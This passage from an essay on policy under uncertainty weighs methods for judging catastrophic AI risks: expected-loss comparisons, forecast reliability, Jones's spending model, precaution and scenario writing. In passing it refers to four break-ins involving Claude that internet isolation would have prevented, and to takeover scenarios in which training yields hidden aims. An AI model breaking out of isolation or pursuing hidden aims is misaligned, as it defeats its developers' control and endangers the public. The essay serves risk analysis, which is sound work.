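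A common reply is that the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. Engineers have counted engine failures over many millions of flight hours, and astronomers have records of past asteroid impacts. If astronomers calculated that a new telescope had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, a government could reasonably use that figure. A one-in-1,000 estimate for an AI takeover is much larger, but it comes mainly from judgment and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

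This is a good reason to lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. Someone who distrusts the argument and cuts their estimate from 1% to 0.01% still has a yearly probability 80 times the break-even figure.

### How much can an action change?

People who work on AI safety often answer the mugging objection by saying that the probability of disaster is high. Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, considers the objection irrelevant to AI for this reason. Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this answer misses the point, because the relevant probability is the chance that an action makes a difference.

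In Thornley's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. Paying him would be foolish even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the chance that he can affect the result is minute.

If screening orders for synthetic DNA lowered the yearly chance of the million-death attack from 1% to 0.7%, it would save an expected 3,000 lives a year. An alignment programme could save as many by lowering the yearly chance of extinction by about one in 2.7 million, whether that chance started at 10% or at 0.1%.

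Thornley thinks one person's chance of averting disaster is high enough that the objection doesn't apply, since the outcome is still undecided and most people are a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. These reasons only weakly support any particular number. A reader also pointed out that the stranger in the story can only help or do nothing, whereas people who try to make AI safer may make it more dangerous. Many of them believe that some of their colleagues' projects do this. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of preventing a disaster minus the chance of causing one.

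The mugging objection is much weaker for governments. A law that applies to every leading AI company can change the probability of catastrophe far more than one researcher can, although it can also do more damage if it is mistaken.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these numbers at all. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

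- Past cases: an insurer can count accidents among similar drivers.
- Theory: astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and some physics to estimate how often a large one will happen.
- Personal judgment: a forecaster can ask for trust because earlier forecasts were accurate.

They think all three ways of justifying a probability estimate fail for extinction from AI. Such an extinction has no close precedent, and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop. A forecaster's record doesn't help either, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

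They demonstrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never gives an answer below 1%. F is better, but the difference affects only one forecast in a hundred, and then only slightly. If *ε* is G's minimum, F's average advantage under a common scoring rule is roughly *ε*². Luck affects the average score too, by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, *N*. F's advantage becomes visible only when

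N ≈ 1/ε⁴

which is about 100 million forecasts for a minimum of 1%. Under another popular rule, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. By the first formula, detecting a minimum of one in 800,000 would take about 4 × 10²³ forecasts, so no track record could settle which side of the break-even figure is right.

This argument shows only that exaggeration would be hard to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to suspect that forecasters do exaggerate. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that already worry about existential risk. The scoring rule in the example also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters also have reasons to underestimate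 the risk, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the existential risk were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This is a strong reply to their rejection of restrictions, but it does not weaken their criticism of the numerical risk estimates.

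In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities. Hickman argued that numerical forecasts let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and can be used alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of AI progress, but they object that someone who predicts progress well may still be bad at estimating the chance of extinction.

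Price replies that a government can't avoid the choice, since doing nothing is also a decision. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers warned NASA of the danger without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgment.

The criticism applies less to misuse, because researchers can test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work and can study records of past attacks. But they still largely have to guess how many people would try to start an epidemic, and an attack that killed hundreds of millions would be as unprecedented as an AI takeover.

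### When the reasoning may be wrong

An estimate can also be too low because the argument behind it is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is sound. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical error. The full probability is

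P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

The test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Suppose such a calculation has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a billion, which is still very small but 10³¹ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

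The same reasoning makes it hard to defend a very low estimate of misalignment risk. Suppose someone has an argument that a takeover is practically impossible, but would put the yearly chance of extinction at one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. They would have to believe the argument had less than a one-in-800 chance of being flawed to keep the total below the break-even figure, and few arguments about future technology deserve that much confidence.

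The chance that an argument is flawed can lower high estimates too. Suppose an argument implies an 80% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were. The overall risk is then 57.5%. Allowing for mistakes moves an estimate towards what its author would believe without the argument.

That fallback figure is hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a model can't be used to calculate the chance that it is wrong, or the size of the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues' formula can therefore show that a tiny estimate is untrustworthy without providing a better one. This problem usually matters less for misuse. For example, if an argument puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1%, and there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the real figure is 3%, the combined estimate is only 1.2%.

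### How much should society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value US government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

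In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a fixed period. They should increase spending on safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. This gives

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The remaining risk is *δ*, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income.

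The full model gives a much higher answer. Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
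| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Future generations also count, to a modest extent | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero. Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

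ξ × T × W < 1

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years available, and *W* is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to eliminate the removable risk. In the main example, the product *ξTW* is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and society should spend nothing.

With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the cut-off below which society should spend nothing is a risk of about 0.3% per decade. The median superforecaster's estimate from 2022 comes to about 0.05% per decade, so by this rule society should spend nothing, even though the same estimate makes misalignment the larger risk in the example at the start of this section. Spending on the larger of two risks can still be a poor use of money if it does little to reduce that risk.

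But Jones's model doesn't include the especially cheap precautions that real companies have. Proper isolation from the internet would probably have prevented all four break-ins involving Claude, at far less than 1% of GDP. Such precautions can be worthwhile even if the best level of spending in the model is zero.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that a well-meaning government would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if it accepted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of that risk. Their calculation assumes that this spending would remove the risk completely, which no known programme could guarantee. The result is therefore better evidence of how much safety would be worth than of how much to spend.

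In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two dangers in mind: an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. Jones's model combines them into a single probability that everyone dies, so it leaves out most misuse catastrophes and any takeover in which people survive but permanently lose control.

Jones's $10 million figure can still be used to value the prevention of smaller disasters. A 1% yearly chance of a million deaths gives each person in the world a risk of dying of about one in 800,000 a year. Eliminating that risk would be worth $12.50 a year to each American, or roughly $4 billion for the whole country, the same as eliminating a one-in-800,000 yearly chance of extinction.

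### Precaution

The *precautionary principle* is an alternative to estimating costs and benefits. In its moderate form, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. In its strict form, nobody may begin a dangerous activity until they have shown it is safe. Price defends the related idea that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be lower when the possible harm is greater.

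AI companies already follow the moderate form in some cases. In 2025, several of them added safeguards against biological weapons without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous or for an estimate of how many people wanted such weapons.

A serious problem with the strict form is that caution can also lead to deaths. Jones's August 2025 slides summarise his earlier work on how much extinction risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. People who gain little from extra wealth should accept a risk of no more than about 2%. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even they should accept about 25%. For someone who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe.

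That result depends on AI producing the cures and on ignoring future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from a delay in curing cancer. A delay would also do less harm if developers could get many of the medical benefits from limited tools. The strict principle doesn't help weigh any of this, because it covers only the harm from going ahead.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

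Each of these methods requires someone to think of the danger first. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find dangers nobody has considered and then estimate how much harm they would do. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the results and begin again with a new scenario.

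The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and had them estimate their losses. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, which gives insurers enough detail to make the estimate.

Suppose catastrophes of one kind happen once a century on average and cost $500 billion each, for an expected loss of $5 billion a year. In Carpenter and colleagues' model, an analyst who doesn't write scenarios notices only some of these possibilities. An analyst who noticed 20% of them would underestimate the loss by $4 billion a year.

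In one scenario of AI misuse, a terrorist asks an AI for toxic molecules that are cheap to make, produces five vials of a nerve agent in a laboratory, and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. A detailed story like this shows where someone could have intervened. If the AI's operator detected the request, security agencies could check laboratories for the necessary materials before the attack.

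Vivid stories can make unlikely events seem likely, so Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another, the underwriters, to estimate their probabilities. This works only if the underwriters are good at spotting implausible stories. If they are as frightened as the writers, the process could make the estimates higher and less accurate than they would be without it. The model also assumes that errors in estimating costs average out to zero, and no one can check this for events that never happen.

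The method is better suited to misuse than to misalignment. For misuse, underwriters can use data on nerve agents and subway ridership. To price an AI takeover, they would need to know how often training produces hidden aims and whether anyone would notice in time. They would also have to put a cost on humanity losing control, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to estimate. Writing the scenario could still help people find ways to prevent a takeover.

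### Applying the rules to both risks

| Rule | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Compare expected losses** | Even attacks that kill a small share of humanity can justify action | Can justify action at probabilities too small to check |
| **Ask how much an action changes the probability** | Trials can test parts of some safeguards | Few measurements exist, and some projects may increase the risk |
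| **Choose policies that help even if existential risk is negligible** | Screening DNA orders and fixing software flaws | Isolating test systems and keeping reliable shut-off controls |
| **Allow for mistakes in the reasoning** | Usually a small change | Makes estimates close to 0% or 100% hard to defend |
| **Use Jones's model** | Covers only attacks that could kill everyone | Large spending if the risk is about 1% and spending works, otherwise perhaps none |
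| **Take precautions before there is proof** | Restrict dangerous knowledge and access | Restrict autonomy, or in the strict form stop development |
| **Pair scenario writers with underwriters** | Existing data can support some estimates | More useful for finding safeguards than for setting a price |

The rules most often lead to the same decision when a precaution is cheap and has other benefits. Screening DNA orders would also hinder terrorists who don't use AI. Keeping test systems off the internet prevents accidents whether or not a model has aims of its own. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from criminals and preserves its developer's ability to shut it down. These measures are worth their cost even if we don't know whether the yearly chance of extinction is above one in 800,000.

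Views differ on expensive measures, above all a halt to developing more capable AI. The strict precautionary principle favours a halt, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose one. Anyone comparing expected losses would need to know how much a halt would lower the probability of catastrophe. That depends on whether rival companies and countries would also stop, and what safety researchers could achieve in the time gained.
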